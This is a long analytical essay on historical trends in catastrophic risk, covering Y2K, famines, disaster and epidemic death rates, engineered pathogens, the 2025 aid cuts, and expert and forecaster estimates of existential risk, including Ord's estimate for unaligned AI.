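Neither incident came close to a global catastrophe. Power stations, farms and water pumps stayed intact, many organizations switched to paper, and computers that didn't run Windows kept working. NotPetya cost about 0.01 per cent of world output in 2017. To kill 80 million people, a software failure would probably have to cause a blackout as long and widespread as the worst a solar storm might cause. Such a failure is most plausible in a war, when an attacker could keep disabling systems while people tried to restore them.

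### The year-2000 problem

Many early programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory. Programmers realized that on 1 January 2000 these programs might treat the year as 1900, and that bank, power and telephone systems could fail at the same time. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 to $600 billion checking and repairing their systems. The United States and Russia put officers side by side in Colorado over the new year so that neither country would mistake a computer error for a missile attack.

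Very little went wrong. The United States could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome.

Sceptics think much of the spending on Y2K repairs was unnecessary, because countries such as Italy and Russia prepared far less and had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had already made for other customers. Engineers had also found real faults in tests before 2000. It made sense to check power grids and banks, where a failure could have spread, but many offices could have waited and fixed whatever failed.

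The year-2000 problem was unusually easy to prepare for because people knew its cause and date in advance. Nobody knows when advanced AI, another product of computing, might fail, and experts disagree about how. AI could improve defences against catastrophes, as it already has in weather forecasting, or it could cause them. Computing's net effect on catastrophic risk may depend more on AI than on anything computers have done so far.

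## Medicine, food security and disaster protection

Famine, epidemics and natural disasters are far older threats than nuclear weapons or global warming, and for most of history they probably killed more people than war did. Each now kills a much smaller share of humanity than it did a century ago, although the decline has been less steady for epidemics.

### Famine deaths

A "great famine" is one that kills at least 100,000 people. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, great famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 but fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Average annual deaths fell from about 1.3 million to about 170,000. World population averaged roughly 2 billion in the earlier period and nearly 6 billion in the later one, so the death rate fell from about 65 per 100,000 people a year to about 3.

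China's famine of 1959 to 1961 caused about 30 million of those deaths. Without it, the earlier average falls to about a million a year, still six times the later one. Well over half of all famine deaths since 1860 occurred in China and India, according to Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?*

Famines have become much smaller but not much rarer. About five great famines began in each decade before 1950, and about four in each decade since.

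The early figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) explains that the foundation's researchers regard their list as a catalogue rather than a strict dataset, and enter "100,000+" when they have no better estimate. Some old famines left no record, which makes the early totals too low, but careful demographic work tends to produce lower tolls than contemporary reports did, so other errors make them too high. None of these errors is large enough to account for a twentyfold fall in the death rate.

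### Production, transport and politics

Harvests per person have grown enormously, partly because of synthetic fertilizer, but food shortages explain fewer famines than one might expect. In Bangladesh in 1974, prices soared and people starved although the food available per person had not fallen. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) reports one explanation, that floods led people to expect a poor harvest, and panic buying and speculation then created the shortage they feared.

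Transport made a clearer difference. Similar droughts in northern China led to 9 to 13 million deaths in the 1870s and about half a million in the 1920s. Our World in Data attributes much of the improvement to better transport, which let relief arrive quickly. This fits the evidence from India's railways, though China's relief effort was also better organized in the 1920s.

Better health also reduces famine deaths, because many victims die of infections that a well-fed person would survive. Children under five usually account for half to two-thirds of the extra deaths, so measles vaccine and clean water can save many lives even when food is short.

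Poverty and war now matter more than weather as causes of famine. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* finds that once a country's income reaches about $1,100 per person a year, in 2011 dollars, bad weather or an economic shock no longer causes a great famine there. War can push a country back below that level, as it did in Syria and Yemen. The threshold is based on past cases and may not hold in future, since countries above it also tend to have better roads and governments. Still, the last country to suffer a great famine without being at war was North Korea, in the 1990s. About one war in ten now leads to a great famine, and since 1980 these famines have killed about as many people as the fighting has.

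### The Chinese famine of 1959–61

World population was about 3 billion in 1960, so the Chinese famine would meet the 1 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe if it killed about 30 million people. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million or more, so the famine may or may not have met the threshold.

During the Great Leap Forward, the government merged family farms into huge communes and sent millions of farmers to build dams and make steel. Grain output fell by more than a quarter between 1958 and 1960. Local officials, under pressure to report success, claimed record harvests, and the state based its share of the grain on those false figures. It exported about 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959 while people in the countryside starved.

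The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the opposite of the usual pattern. Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from more productive regions and did not adjust its quotas when harvests there fell short of expectations. They also calculate that the countryside as a whole kept enough food that people could have avoided a severe famine by sharing it more evenly.

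Better technology could not prevent the famine, because the government controlled its use. Trains that could have brought relief took grain away, and officials used modern communications to enforce quotas across a country of more than 600 million people. A weaker state could have made the same mistakes, but probably not everywhere at once. The famine eased after 1960, when the government began importing grain, took less of it from farmers, and gave them back some control over their land.

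### The return of famine

Alex de Waal, who leads the World Peace Foundation's famine research, said in the Irish Times article *Deaths from famine are rising from Sudan to Gaza* (2025) that famines began to return about ten years ago. A UN-backed panel declared a famine in part of Sudan in August 2024 and another in Gaza a year later. Both happened during wars in which armed forces kept food from civilians, although the world had plenty of it. After the ceasefire of October 2025 let more food into Gaza, the panel no longer found famine there.

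Famines killed more than a million people between 2020 and 2023, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. That is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people a year, up from an unusually low rate in the early 2000s but close to the average since 1970 and about a twentieth of the average before then. Food technology offers little protection against a further increase if wars become more common.

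### Disaster deaths

Researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium maintain the EM-DAT database, the main source for disaster deaths. The table combines decade averages from *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (Gresser, 2023) with the latest annual count from EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026).

| Period | Deaths per year | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
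| 1920s | 524,000 | 26 |
| 1970s | 99,000 | 2.5 |
| 2010s | 45,000 | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 16,607 | 0.2 |

The table makes the decline look smoother and larger than it was. Drought accounts for 472,400 of the 524,000 annual deaths in the 1920s, and nearly all of those came from three droughts, in China in 1920 and 1928 and in the Soviet Union in 1921. These deaths occurred in famines, so the famine figures include them too. Excluding drought, the death rate fell about fourfold between the 1920s and the 2010s instead of fortyfold.

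The recent drought figures are also too low. EM-DAT's data give about 20,000 drought deaths for the whole of the 2010s, while the World Peace Foundation puts the toll of Somalia's 2011 famine alone at 260,000. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* acknowledges that the database misses most drought deaths because they happen indirectly, through hunger.

A single disaster in China or India can change the average annual death toll for a whole decade. Estimates of deaths in China's 1931 floods range from about 420,000 to 4 million, which adds between 42,000 and 400,000 a year to the average for the 1930s. EM-DAT lists 1.5 million deaths from an Indian drought between 1965 and 1967. The official count of starvation deaths in Bihar, the worst-affected state, was about 2,400. That was surely too low, but many historians think relief kept the drought's death toll far below 1.5 million.

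Even recent averages depend on a few events. Hannah Ritchie's *How many people died in disasters in 2024?* (Sustainability by Numbers) gives an average of 13,700 deaths a year for the 2010s, compared with Gresser's 45,000. Her figure excludes deaths from extreme temperatures and, apparently, the 2010 Haitian earthquake. That earthquake and a Russian heatwave the same year killed about 280,000 people, which adds 28,000 a year to the decade's average.

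Small disasters cause the opposite problem. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* shows that the early records include mostly large events, so ordinary floods and storms a century ago caused more deaths than were recorded. EM-DAT strongly recommends leaving data from before 2000 out of trend analyses. Deaths have fallen, but the data are too incomplete to measure the fall to the nearest 10 per cent.

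The figure for 2025 is provisional, and it is low partly by luck, because there was no huge earthquake or cyclone. It also leaves out most deaths from heat. EM-DAT cites a provisional estimate of 16,469 heat deaths in European cities that summer, which would nearly double the world total.

### Why disasters kill fewer people

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, tried to measure vulnerability separately from hazard and exposure. They used an insurer's records of 16,412 floods, storms, heatwaves and other weather disasters between 1980 and 2016. For each disaster, they divided the deaths by the number of people living that year within a circle around its centre. They repeated this with radii from 50 to 400 kilometres because the records don't give the area affected.

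Deaths per person exposed to disasters fell about 6.5-fold between the 1980s and the decade from 2007 to 2016. The rate in poorer countries went from nearly 11 times the rate in richer ones to 4.4 times. Extra income reduced the death rate most where incomes were lowest, presumably because the first warning systems and solid buildings save more lives than later improvements do. Total deaths did not fall significantly, because many more people had moved into dangerous places.

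Two features of the method probably exaggerate the improvement in protection. Formetta and Feyen used the median disaster of each kind in each year, which barely reflects the rare ones that kill the most people. The number of recorded disasters also rose by about 17 a year. If better reporting added many small disasters with few deaths, the median would have fallen even if nobody had become safer.

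A more recent study avoids much of this problem by using only the deadliest events. B. B. Cael analysed nearly 2,000 of them since 1988 and found that floods and storms in Asia had become both less frequent and less deadly. He thinks this saved about 350,000 lives (University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*). In Africa, deadly floods and storms became more frequent, mainly because more people live on flood plains.

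Physical protection can greatly reduce deaths from disasters. The 1998 flood on China's Yangtze River was bigger than the 1931 flood but killed only about 4,150 people, partly because the embankments were stronger, according to *Deadliest natural disasters in history*.

Forecasters knew that the Bhola cyclone of 1970, Bangladesh's deadliest storm, was coming. A survey afterwards found that about 90 per cent of people in the area had known about the storm, but only about 1 per cent had taken refuge in a strong building. Many had no such building nearby, and the warnings did not make clear how high the sea would rise. Most of the lives saved since then therefore depended more on shelters, and on volunteers who persuaded people to use them, than on better forecasts.

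Gresser compares Bhola, which had winds of 145 miles an hour, with Cyclone Amphan, which had winds of 150 and killed 26 people in Bangladesh in 2020. The comparison overstates the effect of Bangladesh's defences, because Amphan weakened before it reached land and came ashore in India. But Bangladesh's government had also moved more than 2 million people to shelters. In 2008, Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar, across the Bay of Bengal. India's weather service had warned Myanmar's government two days ahead, but officials evacuated few people and then obstructed foreign aid. Satellites could track storms for both countries, but only Bangladesh had built a system for acting on the information.

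Earthquakes still account for most of the years with the highest disaster death tolls, because nobody can predict them and a warning gives seconds at best. Strong buildings are the main defence. Protective works can also create new dangers. When Storm Daniel hit Libya in 2023, two neglected dams burst above the city of Derna and killed thousands of people in one night. Cael estimates that a flood or storm as deadly as Daniel will hit Africa only once every few centuries.

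### Sanitation, antibiotics and vaccines

There is no reliable global record of deaths from epidemics. EM-DAT covers epidemics poorly, and most countries did not record causes of death a century ago. The United States has one of the better long records. Infectious diseases killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900, 283 in 1937 and 36 in 1980. Most of the decline came before antibiotics were widely available, and clean water, sewers, better food and less crowded housing probably explain much of it.

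Antibiotics made bacterial epidemics much less dangerous. Untreated bubonic plague kills roughly half its victims, while prompt treatment cuts that to about a tenth. A plague outbreak that began in China in the nineteenth century killed about 12 million people, mostly in India, and modern antibiotics would have saved most of the victims. But bacteria evolve resistance, and resistant infections already cause more than a million deaths a year.

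Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, several times as many as both world wars. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign, the disease was still killing about 2 million people a year. Health workers first tried to vaccinate whole populations, then found they could stop outbreaks faster by locating each patient and vaccinating everyone nearby. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

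Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat gave long protection. Eradication also required the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate during the Cold War. But it left a smaller risk, because countries then stopped routine vaccination. Most people alive today have no immunity, and one American and one Russian laboratory still keep the virus.

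Other vaccines have saved about 154 million lives since 1974, including about 94 million saved by measles vaccine, according to a WHO-led study published in 2024. Most of the people saved would have died of diseases that were always present, so vaccines, like cleaner air, have mainly reduced ordinary deaths. They also let governments respond to a new pandemic, which matters more for catastrophic risk.

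### Pandemics since 1918

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 17–100 million | 0.9–5.5% |
| Influenza, 1957–58 | 1–4 million | 0.03–0.14% |
| Influenza, 1968–70 | 1–4 million | 0.03–0.11% |
| HIV, worst ten years (2000–09) | About 19 million | 0.3% |
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 18–35 million | 0.2–0.4% |

Only the 1918 influenza clearly approached or passed the 1 per cent threshold. Estimates of its death toll vary widely, largely because China kept few records and researchers have to infer India's toll, perhaps 12 to 20 million, from its censuses. At the same death rates, a pandemic today would kill roughly 80 to 450 million people. Many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia after influenza damaged their lungs, so antibiotics would prevent some of those deaths today if hospitals had enough beds and drugs.

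HIV has killed about 44 million people since the early 1980s, too slowly to qualify as a global catastrophe. Combination drug treatment, which arrived in 1996, turned it from a usually fatal disease into a manageable one for people who can get the drugs. Annual deaths fell from about 2.1 million in 2004 to 630,000 in 2024.

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine 66 days later. Britain authorized a vaccine on 2 December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. At that pace, a COVID-19 vaccine would have arrived in 2024, after nearly everyone had caught the virus.

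The speed came from decades of earlier work on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, and from governments that paid companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also a fairly easy target, whereas HIV still has no vaccine after more than forty years of research. Developing a vaccine quickly helps only the people who can get it, and by the end of 2021, fewer than 1 in 10 people in low-income countries had received a dose.

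Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines differ greatly. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated 14 to 20 million in the first year of vaccination. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that vaccines saved about 2.5 million lives between 2020 and 2024. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how deadly infection was and how many people had already caught the virus. Both estimates show a large benefit, but only the higher one suggests that vaccines prevented most of the deaths the pandemic could have caused.

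### How often extreme epidemics occur

In 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues published a statistical study of epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the results. In the tail of that distribution, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza varied between 0.27 and 1.9 per cent over four centuries, because the number of new outbreaks rose and fell. At the recent rate, such an epidemic would be expected about every 400 years, which implies a 22 per cent chance per century. The paper also warns that the chance could triple in the coming decades if people keep disturbing the habitats of animals that carry new diseases.

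Marani and colleagues estimated the distribution of epidemic intensities using data from before 1945, when antibiotics and most vaccines did not exist. Their result could therefore overstate the danger today, but it could also understate it, because no historical epidemic came from a deliberately altered pathogen.

### Hazards from microbiology

Scientists can use much of the same knowledge to prevent disease or to spread it. During the Second World War, Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and attacked Chinese towns with plague and other diseases. Historians still dispute how many people the attacks killed. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built the largest such programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military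 laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The convention has no inspectors, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons.

Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the accident stayed local. A contagious germ could spread around the world, including to the country that released it. That makes such germs unattractive to most governments, but it doesn't prevent accidents or deter people who want to kill indiscriminately.

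An accident or failed experiment may already have caused one pandemic. In 1977 an influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union that was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza normally changes every year, so the virus had probably been kept frozen since then. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people were still immune, and killed an estimated 700,000.

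The two main explanations are that the virus escaped from a laboratory or that researchers gave people a live vaccine that was not weakened enough. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, leaned towards the vaccine explanation. It would explain the timing, since an outbreak of swine influenza in 1976 had renewed interest in vaccines against this type of virus. But the most direct evidence for it is a second-hand account of a trial on military recruits, and Chinese scientists denied at the time that a laboratory was responsible.

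The origin of COVID-19 is also unresolved. A WHO advisory group said in 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared important data.

Even if research caused both pandemics, microbiology has so far saved many more people than it has killed, but that could change. A 5 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 3 billion people would mean 150 million expected deaths, about as many as childhood vaccines have prevented since 1974.

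### Larger events than any on record

None of the three declines shows how likely a much larger disaster is, just as 81 years without a nuclear war doesn't show that the risk of one is small. At Marani's rate of about one pandemic as intense as that of 1918 every 400 years, the chance of seeing none in the 106 years since 1920 would be 77 per cent, even if medicine had made no difference.

Natural disasters present the same difficulty. *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (2021) uses extreme value theory, which estimates the chance of rare large events from the largest ones observed. But the EM-DAT disaster database begins in 1900, so it omits the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which ruined harvests as far as Europe and New England. Eruptions of that size happen perhaps once or twice in a thousand years. Shelters and embankments would do little against a worldwide harvest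 failure, although trade, grain stocks and relief agencies might help much more than they could in 1815.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Some of these protections have recently weakened. Worldwide health aid fell by about a fifth in 2025, to $39 billion, mostly because the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and cancelled many of its programmes. The United States also cancelled nearly $500 million of research on messenger RNA vaccines and, in January 2026, left the WHO. Cancelling the vaccine research could matter most for catastrophic risk, because messenger RNA is one of the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus.

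Most estimates of the resulting deaths come from models. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* projected more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the American cuts continued. It assumed the past link between aid and lower mortality was causal, and it could not predict how much of the lost funding other donors or local governments would replace. The Gates Foundation estimated that deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, which would be the first increase this century.

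Direct measurements are less complete. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, reported that fewer people were receiving preventive HIV drugs in several countries, including Burundi and Uganda. Those losses will increase infections before they increase deaths. Measles has also returned to some rich countries, which has more to do with falling vaccination than with aid. The United States had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most since 1992, and Canada lost its measles elimination status.

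The cuts have also made their effects harder to measure. The United States stopped paying for the household surveys that many poor countries use to estimate child deaths, and its Famine Early Warning Systems Network went offline for several months in 2025. USAID had also supported the collection of the disaster data in EM-DAT's latest report.

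## Whether total catastrophic risk has risen since 1900

Whether total catastrophic risk has risen since 1900 depends on the size of the catastrophe. The risk of events that kill millions of people has fallen relative to world population. For events that kill 1 to 10 per cent of humanity, the record is too short to show whether the risk has changed. The risk of existential catastrophe has probably risen, but most estimates of the increase rest on judgements about technologies still in development.

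### Events that kill millions

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. It divides each event's death toll by the world population when the event began. Eighty-five events each killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. That threshold was about 1.6 million deaths in 1900 and is about 8 million today.

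Steinhardt counts nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second half, including the Chinese famine of 1959–61 and the Korean War. If each of these 19 events had been equally likely to fall in either half, the chance of three or fewer in the second half would be about 0.2 per cent. This figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because some of the events helped cause others. But better record-keeping can't explain the fall, since records improved over the century, which would have raised the later count.

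Part of the fall comes from setting the threshold as a share of world population. The wars in Vietnam and Congo each killed well over a million people by common estimates, a toll that would have been close to or above 0.1 per cent of humanity in 1900. COVID-19 killed more people than most earlier epidemics. The number of events that kill a million people has therefore fallen less than Steinhardt's count suggests. Famine has declined by either measure, because annual deaths fell steeply while world population grew.

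Steinhardt expects the improvement in food production and storage to last. He is less confident that the decline in major wars will last, because he attributes it to American dominance, which may be ending.

### Events that kill 1 to 10 per cent of humanity

Only 17 events on Steinhardt's list killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than ten years. Eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, or about one every 50 years.

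Among events that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, those ten times as deadly are roughly a tenth as common. Steinhardt therefore puts the rate of events that kill at least 10 per cent of humanity at about 0.2 per cent a year, or one every five centuries. This figure is rough because it comes from a curve fitted to a handful of events. The same curve predicts that an event killing 0.1 per cent of humanity will occur every five years, but the lists contain only about one every twelve. Either the curve is wrong for smaller events or historians have missed many of them.

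The lists contain far more catastrophes from 1850 to 1950 than from any earlier century, but Steinhardt suspects this is because records improved. He found no statistically significant change in the rate between 1500 and 1900.

Of the events since 1900, the Second World War passes the 1 per cent threshold on every common estimate, the 1918 influenza on nearly every estimate, and the First World War and the Chinese famine on some. Two to four events in 126 years is a rate of 1.6 to 3.2 per cent a year, close to the average since 1500. But all four began between 1914 and 1959, and nothing comparable has happened in the 65 years since 1961. The table shows how likely 65 years without such an event would be at different rates.

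| Yearly chance of an event that kills 1% of humanity | Chance of 65 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 52% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 4% | 7% |
| 6% | 2% |

At the historical rate of 2 per cent a year, there is a 27 per cent chance of a calm this long, so the calm is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. It would have to last until about 2110 before that chance dropped below 5 per cent. The calm is better evidence that the risk has not tripled, but that conclusion assumes a constant yearly risk, and starting the count just after a catastrophe ended makes the evidence look stronger.

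Steinhardt also considers whether the number of catastrophes might depend on economic growth rather than on the passage of time. World output has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so on that theory the past century should have had far more catastrophes per decade than earlier ones. He sees no sign of this in his data.

The record is even less informative about events that kill 10 per cent of humanity. None has occurred since 1900, but there was a 78 per cent chance of that even at the historical rate of 0.2 per cent a year. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply a risk of 0.05 to 0.11 per cent a year of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, which is a quarter to a half of the historical rate from all causes. If those forecasts are right, the total risk has fallen only if medicine and more secure food supplies have removed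 more risk than nuclear weapons have added. They may well have done so, but nobody has measured the reduction.

### Has technology ever caused a global catastrophe?

Steinhardt claims that no technology has caused a catastrophe above the 1 per cent threshold. He infers that the mere existence of new technology can't raise the risk far above the historical rate.

Steinhardt treated technological accidents as a separate category of disaster and found that they had far smaller death tolls than wars and famines. But he counted wars fought with tanks and bombers only as wars, so the technological category leaves out most of the harm that technology has done.

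The Second World War is the clearest counterexample. Earlier wars could be as deadly for their time, but only industrial states could have fought this one. Steinhardt himself stresses that catastrophes usually have several causes, and he counts a changing climate as one cause of the Black Death. By that standard, industry was a cause of the Second World War.

Another weakness of his inference about the future is that the historical rate already includes whatever ships, guns and railways contributed to the catastrophes since 1500, so it can't show that their contribution was small. He makes an exception for technologies that resemble past causes of catastrophe, such as engineered germs, which can copy themselves as natural ones do.

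### The natural risk of extinction

The natural risk of human extinction cannot be estimated by counting past events, but humanity's long survival limits how high it could be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates this limit. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10 per cent.

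The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, is about 2 million years old. Using that longer record, Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues conclude that the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. This is their most optimistic limit. The genus has survived even though several of its species died out, so its record is an imperfect guide to the risk for a single species.

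Other evidence fits a low natural risk. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and there have been about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions occur every 17,000 years. If each one caused extinction, the risk would be about five times the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. But people in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago.

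The method works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. It gives no information about nuclear war, and it may understate how dangerous a natural disease is now that people travel by air. It also covers only extinction. Civilization didn't exist for most of those 200,000 years, so the record can't show how easily a natural disaster could cause its permanent collapse.

### Ord's estimates for the next century

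In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* gives most of his figures for individual risks.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Multiple of the natural risk |
|---|---|---|
| All natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 3 in 1,000 (1 in 1,000 each) | 30 |
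| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 330 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Other known human risks, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| Unforeseen human risks | 1 in 30 | 330 |
| Total | About 1 in 6 | About 1,700 |

On these figures, existential risk is more than a thousand times its natural level. Technologies already in wide use account for only a thirtyfold increase and less than 2 per cent of the total risk. Engineered pandemics and AI account for about 70 per cent, and the rest comes from other and unforeseen risks. Someone who accepts Ord's figures for nuclear war and the environment but rejects everything else would put the risk at about 1 in 300 a century.

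Existing technologies have still added far more risk at this threshold than they could have removed. Eliminating every natural cause of extinction would have removed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage would have to be one-thirtieth as dangerous as Ord estimates before that benefit could cancel the harm. The gap would be smaller if natural disasters were much more likely to cause permanent collapse than extinction.

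Ord's categories also overlap. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says he thinks great-power war adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century. That is ten times his figure for nuclear war alone, because war could also lead governments to build engineered diseases or unsafe AI. Existing weapons therefore contribute more than the table shows.

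In the same interview, Ord explains that his 1 in 10 estimate for AI combines a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He rates engineered pandemics as far more dangerous than natural ones because someone might design a germ to kill everyone, whereas natural selection favours germs that spread. Other researchers disagree. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a 2017 paper, co-written by Snyder-Beattie, that describes extinction from an engineered germ as extremely unlikely.

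In his 2024 talk, Ord did not give new estimates because he had rounded the originals, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, the latter partly because of the war in Ukraine and the coming end of New START. Funding for work on nuclear arms reduction had also collapsed after its largest donor withdrew.

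He saw no clear trend in the risk from pandemics or AI. COVID-19 vaccines had arrived faster than experts expected, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from what people write, and governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were racing one another.

### What experts and forecasters expect

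The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated total risk by 2100, both the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period and the chance of extinction. The table compares their median estimates, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, with the historical rates. The yearly figures assume that the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100.

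| Estimate | Outcome | Chance by 2100 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's historical rate | At least 10% of humanity dies | 14% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters | More than 10% dies | 9% | 0.12% |
| Experts | More than 10% dies | 20% | 0.29% |
| Natural limit, from the genus *Homo* | Extinction | Under 0.01% | About 0.0001% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 1% | 0.013% |
| Experts | Extinction | 6% | 0.08% |

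The historical rate of catastrophes that kill 10 per cent of humanity lies between the two groups' forecasts, so superforecasters apparently expect the rest of this century to be somewhat safer than the past five centuries, and experts expect it to be somewhat more dangerous. For extinction, the superforecasters' forecast is about 110 times the natural limit, and the experts' is about 700 times the limit.

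The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Because the evidence on each risk is so different, this suggests that general pessimism or optimism explains part of the disagreement.

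The mix of participants may also have affected the results. Readers commenting on the announcement noted that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long emphasized extinction risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks.

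By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so these results don't show which group to trust about 2100. Faster progress in AI is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but it doesn't by itself show that they will be dangerous.

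Other surveys have also produced high estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that experts on catastrophic risk surveyed in 2008 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, close to Ord's 1 in 6. This is weak confirmation of Ord's estimate, because he later worked with the two researchers who ran the survey. A more recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers covered only the risk from AI. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

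### The case for lower estimates

Sceptics object that these numbers look like measurements but are opinions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that data on past deaths are least useful for estimating the risk of extinction. For example, extrapolating from deaths caused by today's AI would suggest almost no risk of extinction, but the concern is about systems that don't exist yet.

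A question's wording can also change the answer. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave extinction a probability about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter when the experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ only by a factor of six.

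Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain, and that his figure for other environmental damage is too high. It is also unclear whether his figure for "unaligned AI" includes people misusing AI that does what they want. More generally, his total may be too high because the largest estimates in a list of many very uncertain risks are the most likely to be overestimates, and here they make up almost the whole sum.

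These objections weaken the 1 in 6 figure much more than they weaken the claim that existential risk has risen. If the risks from engineered pandemics and AI were each a hundred times smaller than Ord thinks, together they would still be about 13 times the natural risk. Anyone who denies that risk has risen has to believe that all human causes together pose a risk of less than about 1 in 10,000 a century. That view is defensible for technologies already in use, since even Ord knows of no established way for a nuclear war with today's arsenals to kill everyone, but it is harder to hold confidently for technologies that nobody has built yet.

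The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. He argues separately that high estimates don't help the case for reducing existential risk in the way many people assume. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) builds on a model of humanity's future that Ord helped develop. In its simplest form, the risk is the same in every century. Removing all the risk from this century then lengthens humanity's future by one century on average, whether the risk is 1 in 6 per century (from five more centuries to six) or 1 in 1,000 (from 999 to 1,000).

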